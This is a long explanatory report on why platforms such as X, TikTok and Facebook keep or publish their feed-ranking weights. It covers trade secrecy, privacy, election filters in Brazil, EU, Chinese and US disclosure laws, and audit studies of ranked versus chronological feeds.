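The argument for secrecy is stronger for the detection rules. An author who can read the exact test for reply bait can reword a post until it passes. Twitter withheld the training code for most of its policy-violation classifiers in 2023 because it worried that people would game them, and X kept its Grok prompts private in 2026. But Narayanan called Twitter's omission significant, because platforms increasingly lower the reach of borderline posts without telling the people who wrote them. Cofone and Strandburg suggest that a company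 could show gameable details to an auditor or oversight body instead of the public. How to design disclosures that inform creators without helping abusers is an open research question, according to *De-centering the (Traditional) User*.

### What could a competitor do with the weights?

Good weights can take a lot of work to find. Facebook needed 40 live tests to improve one set of 13 parameters, and Kuaishou's live-streaming team revised its formula for years. A competitor that could see the weights would avoid some of that work. Companies that expected this might invest less in improving their feeds.

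But a weight is hard to reuse without the predictions it multiplies. At X's weight of 20, a 0.1% chance that a reader will copy a link adds 0.02 points. On a rival app with a large "copy link" button, the typical chance might be 1%. The same weight would then add 0.20 points, as much as a 40% chance of a like, and posts with useful links might crowd out nearly everything else. The rival would have to tune the weight again for its own users.

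The rankings from the two stages in Kuaishou's app agreed most closely when the stages used different weights. Two companies with different users, buttons and prediction models would probably find it even harder to use the same settings.

A platform's data is worth more to a competitor than its parameters. Narayanan explains that two different algorithms trained on the same data generally behave much more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets of data. A rival that had X's weights but not its records of which posts each user liked, skipped or reported would still lack most of what makes X's predictions useful.

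Even so, a competitor could learn something from the weights. X's August list had a high weight for copying a link and almost none for opening a photo, which might suggest experiments to try. A full code release can reveal more, including products that aren't ready. In early December, anyone could read X's unused code for showing only one copy of an image that several accounts had posted.

Companies' research papers make the competition argument look weaker. Engineers at Google, Meta and Kuaishou have described how their systems combine predictions and how they test changes, which another company could adapt to its own data. Most of the papers leave out the values of the weights, even though those are harder to reuse. The companies may publish methods to attract researchers, and they surely omit some valuable details, but competition evidently doesn't require them to keep everything secret.

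Cofone and Strandburg argue that trade secrecy benefits society only if disclosure would prevent innovators from recovering their investment. They note that a company may still recover it through an early lead or network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join. Social networks have unusually strong network effects. When X released its code in August, a commenter on Slashdot called copying the platform "a complete non-starter" because the copy wouldn't have X's users.

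Trade secret law normally allows a competitor to work out an invention independently or take apart a product to see how it works. But an algorithm that runs only on a company's servers can be nearly impossible to reconstruct, so secrecy may last longer than the company needs to recover its costs. Feed weights are a partial exception because they go out of date. X's weight on a like rose by more than 40% between August and December, so the August value is already less useful to a rival.

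X probably left some parts out for commercial reasons. Messing, writing for NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, noted that it was unusual for a company to open up a product so central to how it makes money. X's August release still omitted the auction that selects advertisements, the part most directly tied to its revenue.

Companies formally cite trade secrecy when refusing disclosure. Brazil's 2026 election rules let platforms withhold specific data on trade-secret or foreign-law grounds, according to The Brazilian Report. The chief electoral judge added that clause when softening an earlier draft in the platforms' favour.

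### Privacy

Narayanan, who otherwise favours openness, agrees with platforms that they generally can't release their trained models or training data. The training data includes what people liked, clicked on and reported. Removing names may not make the data anonymous, because a person's history of likes can be distinctive enough to identify them.

Outsiders could also learn about people from a trained model, even if it contains no readable list of anyone's actions. If they could run it on a particular person's history, they might learn that the person is likely to open posts about debt, illness or a political party, an interest the person may never have told anyone about.

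None of this applies to an ordinary ranking weight, because a weight of 5 on replies is the same for millions of people and reveals nothing about any of them. Narayanan says platforms can release their signals and their definition of engagement without releasing their code. The same is true of the weights, which Twitter kept in a separate file.

Privacy is a better argument when a system calculates different weights for each person, as some of Kuaishou's do. Giving almost no weight to comments in someone's feed, for example, could reveal that the person never writes any. A platform could publish the range of weights across its users without identifying anyone, but the range wouldn't show how the platform ranked a particular person's feed.

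### The work of keeping documents current

Platforms rarely publicly cite the work of keeping disclosures up to date as a reason for secrecy, but X's experience suggests that it matters. In January 2026, Musk promised updates every four weeks; the next major release took 16 weeks.

That May release was also incomplete. In *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, Roberg found more than 60 named settings whose values were missing. The code also referred 58 times to a missing set of programs for connecting to X's other services, and there was no file with instructions for building the whole system. Engineers write internal code to run alongside hundreds of other company programs, so separating it for publication takes considerable work.

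Publishing a table of ranking weights takes much less work than releasing code. X's early-December release changed 211 files and added about 15,000 lines, but the only new weight that outside readers pointed out was the one for "not interested". Staff could have announced that change in a sentence. Even while testing several versions, a company could list the weights that most users have and note that some people are in experiments.

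After publication, staff may also have to correct misreadings, as X did when people claimed that one report cancelled 468 likes. A small company might reasonably decide it can't spare anyone for this. This work may explain why a platform with hundreds of engineers doesn't publish all its code, but it hardly explains keeping twenty numbers private.

### Choices that are awkward to defend

Companies that keep their weights private to avoid embarrassment have an obvious reason not to admit it, so outsiders have to infer this motive. Cofone and Strandburg examine it as a principal-agent problem, in which someone acts on another's behalf but has different interests. They treat companies that make important decisions about people as partly agents of the public. If the public can't see how a system works, it can't easily tell whether the company has put its own interests first.

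Companies do think about how their weights would look from outside, even though they might object that they answer to their owners rather than the public, and that ranking a joke is less consequential than refusing someone a loan. Facebook's staff, for example, consulted the communications department when choosing the weight on angry reactions, which they didn't plan to publish.

Selling extra reach can also create legal trouble. In 2023, Twitter's subscription page advertised priority for subscribers' replies but didn't mention the larger boost for their ordinary posts, which Narayanan found in the code. Researcher Jonathan Stray pointed out that if this counted as paid promotion, the US Federal Trade Commission might require Twitter to label those posts as advertisements. Messing thought that evidence in the code might put Twitter in a different legal position than a general announcement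 about its subscription would.

#### Musk's posts and TikTok's heating

In February 2023, Platformer reported that Twitter's engineers had multiplied the scores of Elon Musk's posts by 1,000 after he complained about low view counts. With a factor that large, the rest of the ranking formula hardly matters, because a post with a score of 0.001 would rise to 1 and outrank any ordinary post that scored less than 1.

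Users noticed the effect on their feeds before they knew the reported cause. Techdirt's *Twitter’s Remaining Engineers Appear To Solve Elon Musk’s Complaint* (2023) collected posts from people whose feeds seemed to contain little except Musk, and speculated that a frustrated engineer might have overdone the boost on purpose. The screenshots are consistent with a very large increase, but they can't confirm the exact factor.

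The code that Twitter published the following month included an "author_is_elon" label. The label didn't boost Musk's posts, but it was awkward for Twitter because it showed that the company's testing system tracked its owner separately from other users. A company can avoid questions about such measurements, even innocent ones, by keeping them private.

Forbes reported in January 2023 that TikTok employees could "heat" selected videos, giving them extra views by hand, and that the company had used this to attract influencers and brands. TikTok had generally described its feed as a response to each viewer's interests. A list of ranking weights would not have revealed heating, because employees applied it outside the usual calculation. The public would need a record of such interventions as well as the formula.

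These cases show that platforms have had reason to hide some of their choices, but they don't prove that embarrassment is the main reason for secrecy. Twitter released its weights weeks after the report about Musk, and other companies may have kept theirs private mainly to prevent gaming or to keep them from competitors. A company can also have several motives and give only the one that sounds most respectable.

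#### X's filter for the Brazilian election

Publishing a rule can cause trouble even when a platform has little choice about the rule itself. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court requires services with recommendation systems to keep candidates' profiles and posts out of algorithmic distribution during the campaign. X used code called Brazil2026ElectionFilter to comply, and switched it on when the official campaign opened on August 16, 2026, according to The Brazilian Report.

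The filter removes posts by candidates' registered accounts from the For You feeds of people who don't follow them. Anyone can still find the posts on the candidates' profiles or by searching, and candidates can still pay to promote posts if they include the campaign's tax number. The court aims to reduce the chance that companies' algorithms will treat candidates unequally, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Após descumprir regra, X atualiza algoritmo para impedir que perfil de candidato* (2026).

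X soon faced criticism from Sarah B. Rogers, the US State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy, as Morales (2026) reported on August 17 in *X Changes Brazil Election Algorithm, and the US Calls It Censorship*. Judge Renata Gil of the electoral court replied in The Brazilian Report that the court had not asked X to remove anyone's posts, only to stop recommending them to people who did not follow the candidate.

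Prado (2026), in *Após deixar 1.442 candidatos fora de filtro, X é alvo de denúncia*, reported on August 29 that X's filter had left out 1,442 Brazilian candidates. This could be worse than having no filter, because X could still recommend the missing candidates to strangers while their rivals reached only followers. X updated the system, but the campaign group Sleeping Giants complained to Brazilian electoral prosecutors that X had kept recommending candidates after the fix.

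The court gave X 24 hours to explain the problem and demanded that it preserve data, according to OECD's *Brazilian Electoral Court Demands X Explain Algorithmic Bias in Candidate Recommendations* (2026). This AI-generated summary describes more than 1,500 accounts as excluded from visibility. Prado's description makes it more likely that X had left them out of the filter, which would have kept them visible. Jornal de Brasília's *X aponta lacunas em regra do TSE sobre exclusão de candidatos* (2026) reported that by August 31, X was asking for the rule to be suspended, arguing that it had gaps.

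Because the filter was in the public code, critics could discuss a specific rule with a name and a stated legal basis. A competitor that applied the same court order privately would have been harder to criticise. But X may also have wanted people to see the filter, because it showed that the court, rather than X's own staff, had decided to keep candidates out of strangers' feeds. One Slashdot commenter saw the August release as a way to reveal what governments had forced X to do, and X quoted the Brazilian law in the code directly above the filter.

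## What does the law require platforms to disclose?

The main laws on feed ranking in the European Union, China and the United States do not expressly require platforms to publish numeric ranking weights. None of them required X to release the table it published in August 2026. They usually entitle the public only to a description in words. Regulators can demand much more, and in the EU approved researchers can apply for a platform's internal data.

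| Rule | Who receives the information | What the platform must provide | Does it cover numeric weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 27 | The public | Main parameters and the reasons for their relative importance | Not expressly |
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 40, 69 and 72 | Regulators | Data, documents and explanations of algorithms | Yes, if regulators ask |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Vetted researchers | Data needed to study systemic risks | Possibly, but the platform can object |
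| EU platform-to-business regulation, Article 5 | Business users | Main ranking parameters and the reasons for their relative importance | No, it exempts algorithms |
| China's 2022 recommendation rules | The public | Basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms | No |
| China's 2022 recommendation rules | Regulators | A filing with a self-assessment, and help with inspections | Not expressly, but inspectors could ask |
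| Minnesota's 2024 social media law | The public | Explanations of how the platform judges quality and uses it in ranking | Not as a list of numbers |

### What the public can read in Europe

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which became law in 2022, applies to all online platforms except the smallest companies. Platforms that use a recommender system must describe its "main parameters" in plain language in their terms and conditions and explain any options people have for changing them. The description must include the criteria "most significant" in determining what a person sees, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. It must also give the reasons for the parameters' relative importance.

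"Parameters" here means something close to what platforms call signals, not the learned values inside a prediction model.

Suppose a platform gives a predicted reply a weight of 5 and a predicted like a weight of 0.5. It could say that replies count for more than likes because they take more effort. This statement arguably satisfies Article 27, since it gives two criteria and a reason for their relative importance. It would still be true if the platform raised the reply weight to 50. Such wording can reveal little about the actual weights. In 2017, for example, Facebook said that reactions counted "a little more than likes" when they counted five times as much.

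Verfassungsblog (2023) describes Article 27 as "some progress" and reads it as covering the parameters' relative importance. The law's wording is slightly narrower and refers to the reasons for that importance. A regulator could reply that nobody can judge those reasons without knowing how much the parameters differ in importance. Even then, a platform might be able to comply by sorting its signals into broad groups, as Meta has done for Facebook.

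Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Profiling is the automated analysis of a person's data to predict things such as their interests. A platform can meet this requirement by offering a chronological feed, without revealing anything about its ranked feed.

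The option of a feed without profiling also has to be usable. In October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep that choice, in a case brought by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom. The apps had been switching people back to the profiled feed, for instance when they closed and reopened the app.

The largest platforms must also assess "systemic risks", such as harm to children or to public debate, and publish reports on them. These assessments must cover the design of recommender systems. But platforms write the reports themselves and can remove confidential information before publication. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) points out that X's three annual reports never assessed its Grok chatbot as a risk. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a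 "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system. If a company can leave a chatbot out of its assessment, it can probably describe its ranking system in very general terms.

### What regulators and researchers can demand

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives regulators much broader rights. Article 40 lets the European Commission, or the national regulator where a large platform is established, request any data it needs to check compliance. If either asks, the platform must also explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms.

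The Commission can go further during an investigation. Article 69 lets it inspect a company's premises and require explanations of its algorithms, data handling and business practices, and Article 72 lets it order access to databases and algorithms to monitor compliance. The DSA doesn't list ranking weights separately, but these powers are broad enough to cover a table of weights, its past versions and the experiments behind each change. Regulators must protect trade secrets, so a company can't refuse on the grounds of confidentiality alone.

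The duty to explain matters because documents alone may not be enough. Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA* notes that technical documentation of machine-learning systems is often hard to understand in isolation. For example, an inspector with only X's August table could easily misread the weight of −234 on reports.

Researchers have a narrower route. Before the DSA, platforms' terms of service restricted much of the independent research on social media, according to *Regulating high-reach AI*. Under Article 40, a researcher can now seek internal data from a large platform in these steps:

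1. The researcher applies to a national regulator, explaining why the data is necessary to study a systemic risk in the EU or a platform's efforts to reduce one. The researcher must also be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding and show that the data will be secure.
2. If the application meets the conditions, the regulator in the country where the platform is established sends the platform a formal request. For many large platforms, this is Ireland's media regulator.
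3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can object that it doesn't have the data, or that releasing it would endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then suggest another way to meet the request.
4. The regulator decides whether to change the request.

A researcher studying harassment could ask for the dated history of a platform's reply weight and for measurements of each change's effects. The Commission's detailed rules, in force since October 2025, list A/B test results as an example of data researchers can request. The rules don't exclude the weights themselves, but a platform would probably object that they are trade secrets. The regulator would then have to decide whether the research needs exact values or could use less sensitive data, such as the direction and date of each change.

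A separate part of Article 40 gives researchers access to data already public on a platform, such as posts and their like counts. It does not require platforms to disclose their weights, but it was the basis for one of the first penalties under the DSA.

### The European cases against X

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X on December 18, 2023. On January 17, 2025, it gave X until February 15 to hand over internal documents on its recommender system and any recent changes to it. It also ordered X to keep documents about future changes to its recommender algorithms until the end of 2025, unless the investigation finished sooner, according to Irish Legal News' *Elon Musk’s X told to provide more information to EU investigation*.

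This order addressed a problem for any inquiry into ranking, which is that staff can change a weight in an afternoon. An inspector who sees only the current value may learn nothing about the feed that people complained about. If X raised a multiplier in March and restored it in April, documents from those months would show the change even though the code in May would not.

The Commission also requested access to some of X's commercial APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' software retrieves data. It wanted to study content moderation and how accounts go viral (Armangau, 2025, *European Commission seeks more information from X on algorithms*). This data can show which posts spread, and the internal documents may help explain why.

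On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first decision finding that a company had broken the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes three breaches. X's paid blue checkmark deceived users about which accounts were genuine. Its public database of advertisements was not transparent or reliable enough for outsiders to use. X also failed to give researchers proper access to public data. According to *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026), the Commission based the amount on the gravity, duration and impact of the breaches.

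X was not fined for how it ranked posts or for keeping its ranking weights private. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the law. The approval did not end the Commission's other investigations of the company.

On January 26, 2026, six days after X published its new ranking code, the Commission opened a case on the Grok chatbot, following reports that people were using it to make sexualised images of real people, including children. The Commission also extended its 2023 case to cover all systemic risks from X's recommender, including its switch to a Grok-based system, according to Gazette.ie's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*. X could therefore have broken the law by failing to assess the new ranking model's risks, even if it described the model accurately to the public.

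The Commission can demand more information, carry out inspections and impose interim measures while it investigates. It can also accept binding commitments from X, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*. The chatbot case was still open on December 3, 2026, when Vergnolle called it a test of whether the EU would enforce the DSA despite pressure from the US government. In early November, officials described a case against TikTok as their first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based ranking, so the Commission had apparently issued no findings on X's recommender by then.

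### TikTok and the limits of transparency

The TikTok case concerns the feed's effects on people rather than how well the company describes it. On November 6, 2026, the Commission announced preliminary findings that TikTok had broken the DSA by failing to deal with "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos on subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image. The more a person interacts with one type of video, the more of it the For You feed recommends, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*.

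Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok's alleged breaches fall under Article 34, on assessing risks, and Article 35, on reducing them. The company had identified some of the risks in its own reports, but the Commission concluded that it had neither analysed them properly nor done enough about them.

Investigators obtained internal documents and studied some 20,000 videos, with advice from specialists in mental health and system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, because the alleged harm came from repetition. One official told reporters that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm" (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). The Commission kept its testing methods secret to prevent gaming, which is also the reason platforms give for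 hiding their weights.

The Commission says three TikTok tools fail to get users out of rabbit holes. The method for spreading out similar videos is ineffective, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. A platform could describe all three tools accurately in its terms and conditions and still fail its duty to reduce risks.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what people say they want rather than on implicit signals such as viewing time. In the leaked formula described earlier, this would mean lowering V(playtime), the value given to expected viewing time, and adding or raising terms for stated preferences. An order to do this would go beyond disclosure by changing the weights themselves.

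The duty to explain how a platform tests its algorithms could also matter in cases like Chase Nasca's. Nasca died by suicide in 2022, aged 16, after watching a run of videos about sadness and suicide, and US senators questioned TikTok about his case in August. Martin, citing Bloomberg's report on an internal TikTok review, writes that Nasca was in a control group of about 10% of users who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. TikTok's experiment records could show that it withheld these changes from a control group, but its current ranking weights would not.

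The November findings were the Commission's third set against TikTok in 2026. In February it objected to infinite scrolling and other features that it considered addictive, and in July to how the company protects minors. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). None of the three is final, and TikTok can examine the evidence and respond. The maximum fine is 6% of global annual revenue, or about $11 billion if ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reached the $186 billion that it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

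Meta faces cases that also involve ranking. In April 2024 the Commission began investigating whether Facebook and Instagram had been open enough about lowering the rank of political content and had assessed the risks to public debate. The next month it opened another case on the protection of minors, which covers possible "rabbit hole" effects. In October 2025 it issued preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data.

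### A proposed rule on engagement signals

In September 2026 the Commission proposed a separate law on children's safety online, the KIDS Act. It would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that this provision came directly from the TikTok investigation. Guidelines under the DSA already suggest changing recommender systems to reduce children's exposure to harmful content (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*).

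A ban on relying "solely" on engagement could be hard to enforce without numbers. Suppose a platform ranks videos for children by this invented formula:

score = 1 × expected seconds of viewing + 0.001 × predicted chance of a good survey answer

The formula includes a survey term as well as engagement, but that term can never add more than 0.001 points, the same as a thousandth of a second of viewing, so it would almost never change the order of the feed. To tell whether the platform was following the purpose of the rule, a regulator would need the weights and the usual size of each prediction.

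### The EU's earlier ranking rule

The EU had a disclosure rule for rankings before the DSA. Its 2019 platform-to-business regulation protects companies that sell to consumers through online services, including marketplace sellers and businesses that use social media to reach customers. Article 27 of the DSA, by contrast, mainly protects consumers, according to Pinsent Masons.

Article 5 of the older regulation requires services to set out the main parameters that determine ranking and the reasons for their relative importance. Services need not disclose algorithms, or any information that would be reasonably certain to let people deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results. The regulation also leaves trade secret law intact. A shop on a social network might therefore learn that customer ratings affect its position more than price does, but it has no right to the formula. The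 ranking rule covers only goods and services offered to consumers, so it does not apply to a person who posts holiday photographs.

Article 27 of the DSA has no such exemption for algorithms. But it requires platforms to disclose only the main parameters and the reasons for their importance, so the practical difference for the public may be small.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the 2019 regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Kennedys' *Repeals effected by the Digital Omnibus Regulation proposal* points out that some of the rules the package would repeal have no direct successor. National governments have since favoured keeping some of the regulation's articles, with a review every three years, according to a note from the Council of the EU, which represents them.

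The Council agreed its position on the whole package on October 21, 2026. Four days later, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Parliament had not yet adopted its own position and that members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments. Negotiations can't start until Parliament adopts one, so the ranking rule remains in force for now. Repealing it would have little effect on ordinary social media posts, which Article 27 of the DSA would still cover.

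### The French criminal inquiry

French prosecutors have tried to obtain X's algorithm through criminal law. In July 2025 the Paris prosecutor's office announced an investigation into whether X had tampered with the operation of a data-processing system and fraudulently extracted data. The investigation followed complaints that X had biased its algorithm, including one from Éric Bothorel, a member of parliament.

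X said that the authorities had asked for its recommendation algorithm and for real-time data on all users' posts. The company refused, denied the allegations and called the investigation politically motivated. It also objected to the researchers it said would analyse the material, accusing them of hostility towards X.

A demand for the whole algorithm would presumably include the ranking weights, but prosecutors would need other evidence to establish intent. A weight can show that X valued replies highly, for example, but not that anyone chose the value to favour a political party. Messages between staff, records of changes and the results of experiments would be more useful.

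In February 2026 investigators searched X's offices in Paris. By then prosecutors had widened the case to include material produced by the Grok chatbot. They also summoned Elon Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews in April.

The weights X published that August did not include everything prosecutors had requested in 2025. The August code is for a newer system, so it can't establish how X ranked posts when the complaints began. The release also omits the trained prediction model and the records of what users did.

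### China's rules and filing register

China regulates recommendation algorithms more directly. Rules that took effect on March 1, 2022, require companies to tell users when they use recommendation algorithms and to publish the algorithms' basic principles, purposes and main operating mechanisms. Companies must also let users turn off recommendations based on their personal characteristics, and select or delete the labels the system uses to describe them.

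In China, a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file details with the authorities within ten working days of starting to operate. The filing includes the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text the company intends to publish. In August 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, published its first list of filed algorithms, with 30 entries from companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

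The public part of an entry is a short description. It might list clicks, likes and viewing time as signals an app uses to predict a person's interests, but the rules don't require it to include their weights. The self-assessment goes to the regulator and can contain more. Officials can also inspect companies, which must provide technical and data support, so the state can probably obtain weights that the public cannot. The rules require officials to keep trade secrets confidential.

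From November 2024 to February 14, 2025, the regulator and three other government bodies ran a campaign against common problems with algorithms. Its targets included "information cocoons", in which people see ever more of the same material, and the manipulation of lists of trending topics. In their notice, the four bodies told platforms to publish the principles behind their trending lists and keep better logs so that others could verify those principles. Douyin published its explanation of value weights at the end of March 2025, about six weeks after the campaign ended, without giving any values.

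China's rules cover more than disclosure. They also require companies to promote "mainstream values", which gives the state influence over the goals of ranking. Even a platform that fully disclosed its weights would have to change them if officials disapproved of the results.

### Disclosure and free speech in the United States

The United States has no general federal law like Article 27. In 2024 Minnesota passed the Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act, whose disclosure rules took effect on July 1, 2025. The act requires platforms to publicly explain how they judge the quality of content and how they use those judgements in ranking. They must also publish statistics on how people use the service and information about product experiments.

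The duty to describe experiments is unusual. A table of ranking weights would show a platform's choices but not their effects on people's feeds, which test results could show. But the law relies mainly on explanations, and a company could describe how quality affects ranking without giving a weight for every predicted action. X's 2025 lawsuit against Minnesota concerned a different law, on political deepfakes.

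Texas passed a broader disclosure rule in 2021, requiring large platforms to publish "specific information" about how they curate content and use ranking algorithms. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2022, reasoning that the state may compel businesses to disclose factual information if this doesn't unduly burden their speech. When the Supreme Court took up the Texas law and a similar one from Florida, it did not agree to review the general disclosure rule.

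That case, Moody v. NetChoice, still matters for disclosure. In July 2024 the Supreme Court sent both laws back to the lower courts because those courts had not considered the laws' full range of applications. The majority also said that a platform is engaging in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards. It left open whether the same is true of a feed whose algorithm responds only to users' behavior.

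A weighted sum combines predictions of what a reader is likely to do with the company's decisions about how much each action should count. A platform could argue that giving replies a high weight expresses its view of what makes a good feed, and that the First Amendment therefore protects it from having to reveal or defend that view. A state could answer that the weight is a fact about a product, like an ingredient on a label, and that publishing it does not stop the company from choosing a different weight.

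California required social media companies to tell the state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they moderated such content. In September 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in X Corp. v. Bonta that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment, because they made companies express opinions on controversial subjects. California agreed in February 2025 not to enforce them.

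In the US, a rule requiring platforms to disclose numbers could be legally safer than one requiring explanations. "A predicted reply has a weight of 5" is a factual statement that anyone with access to the system can check, while "replies matter more because conversation is valuable" is closer to an opinion. If this reasoning is right, a US version of Article 27, with its demand for reasons, could be harder to defend than a rule requiring only a table of weights. Courts have not settled the point, and a company could still object that the table would reveal its editorial process or trade secrets.

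Courts may also treat different feeds differently. In September 2025 the appeals court that had ruled for X considered California's limits on personalised feeds for minors. It declined to assume that all such feeds are expressive, because that depends on how each one works. A company that wants its feed protected as speech may therefore have to explain its ranking system to a judge in some detail.

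Congress has considered several disclosure bills. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators introduced in 2022 and 2023, would have given approved researchers access to platform data and required more public information about recommendation algorithms. Neither version passed. The Filter Bubble Transparency Act would have required platforms to tell people when an algorithm used their personal data to rank content, and to offer a version that did not. This choice would have been similar to Article 38's, and the bill included no right to see the ranking weights. The Senate approved the bill in July 2024 as part of a children's safety package, but the House did not pass the package before the session ended.

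## What can outsiders learn without the parameters?

Researchers can record what a platform's feed shows people, or change the feed for some of them and compare the results, without knowing its ranking weights. Most of the studies below had no cooperation from the platform, and none used the right to internal data that EU law now gives approved researchers.

| Method | What researchers do | Main weakness |
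|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | Create accounts that differ in one respect and compare their feeds | The accounts have no real friends or history |
| Donated data | Collect what volunteers' own feeds contain | Volunteers may differ from other users |
| Random assignment | Have some people use the ranked feed and others a chronological one | The two feeds differ in many ways at once |
| Reordering extension | Move posts in a person's browser before they appear | It doesn't work in phone apps |
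| Purpose-built feed | Write a ranking system for an open network | Other platforms' systems may behave differently |

Test accounts give researchers the most control. A researcher could open two accounts that follow the same people, linger on every video about dieting with only one, and see how quickly the feeds diverge. One pair isn't enough, because the platform may have put the two accounts in different A/B tests. Studies of how a feed affects people, such as whether it changes their opinions, need real users.

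### Comparing ranked and chronological posts

A feed full of angry posts may only reflect the accounts a person chose to follow. To separate that choice from the effect of ranking, researchers compare the top posts in the ranked feed with the newest posts from followed accounts.

*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) used data donated by volunteers to estimate how ranking changed the visibility of accounts they followed. For 51 volunteers on the far left, ranking increased the visibility of far-left accounts they followed by 21.8%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.0% to 42.6%, so the direction is fairly clear but the size isn't. The visibility of right-leaning accounts they followed fell by 11.2%, but the interval ran from a 32.8% fall to a 12.4% rise, so there may have been no effect.

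For a larger study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023 to ask what they thought of the posts. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, covering the page so that nobody saw the tweets before rating them. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, about twenty each, in random order.

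The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological tweets, measured in standard deviations of the chronological ones:

| Participants' rating | Ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
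| Wanting to see tweets like this one | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see political tweets like this one | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall but liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones. Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets they wanted.

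Milli and colleagues then built a third list from the same tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. This list contained less anger and hostility, mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's opponents, including attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, the list contained far fewer hostile tweets without giving the reader's own side more space. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a platform applying the same rule to thousands of tweets might get a different result.

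*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds with what people say matters to them in life. In September and October 2024, the researchers surveyed 715 US users of X about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security, and collected their ranked and chronological feeds. A language model labelled the values expressed in each post. The researchers calculated a rank correlation for each person, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and 0 if they are unrelated.

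Participants' own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that ranking amplified. The correlation with amplified values was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A repeat of the study gave −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans, so the evidence of a mismatch is much stronger for Democrats.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the difference. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but Democrats' replies were slightly negatively correlated with their values. If people reply to argue and the ranking system treats a reply as interest, it will show them more to argue with. But the data on replies are limited. The researchers recorded 961 labelled actions by 149 people, and replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. They say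 the mechanism still needs a causal test.

### Assigning people to a feed

Comparing posts can't show whether a feed changes anyone's mind. Gauthier and colleagues therefore assigned people to feeds at random, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. The results depended on which feed people had used before the experiment:

| Feed before the experiment | People | Change tested | Effect on political attitudes |
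|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 1,206 | Moving to the ranked feed | More conservative on several topics |
| Ranked | 3,759 | Moving to the chronological feed | None detected |

In the first group, 25% of those who moved to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological one. Those who moved were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. In the second group, the differences on both questions were no more than about one point and not statistically significant. The second group was three times as large as the first, so a small sample can't explain the lack of significant differences.

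The two groups were different people, and nobody in the experiment went from the chronological feed to the ranked one and back again, so the experiment doesn't show whether turning off the ranked feed would undo a change in views that it had caused. The people in the second group were already using the ranked feed when the study began, so it may have influenced them long before anyone measured their views.

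One explanation is the lasting effect on whom people follow. In the first group, 11.7% of those who moved to the ranked feed followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The chronological feeds of those who moved also contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts.
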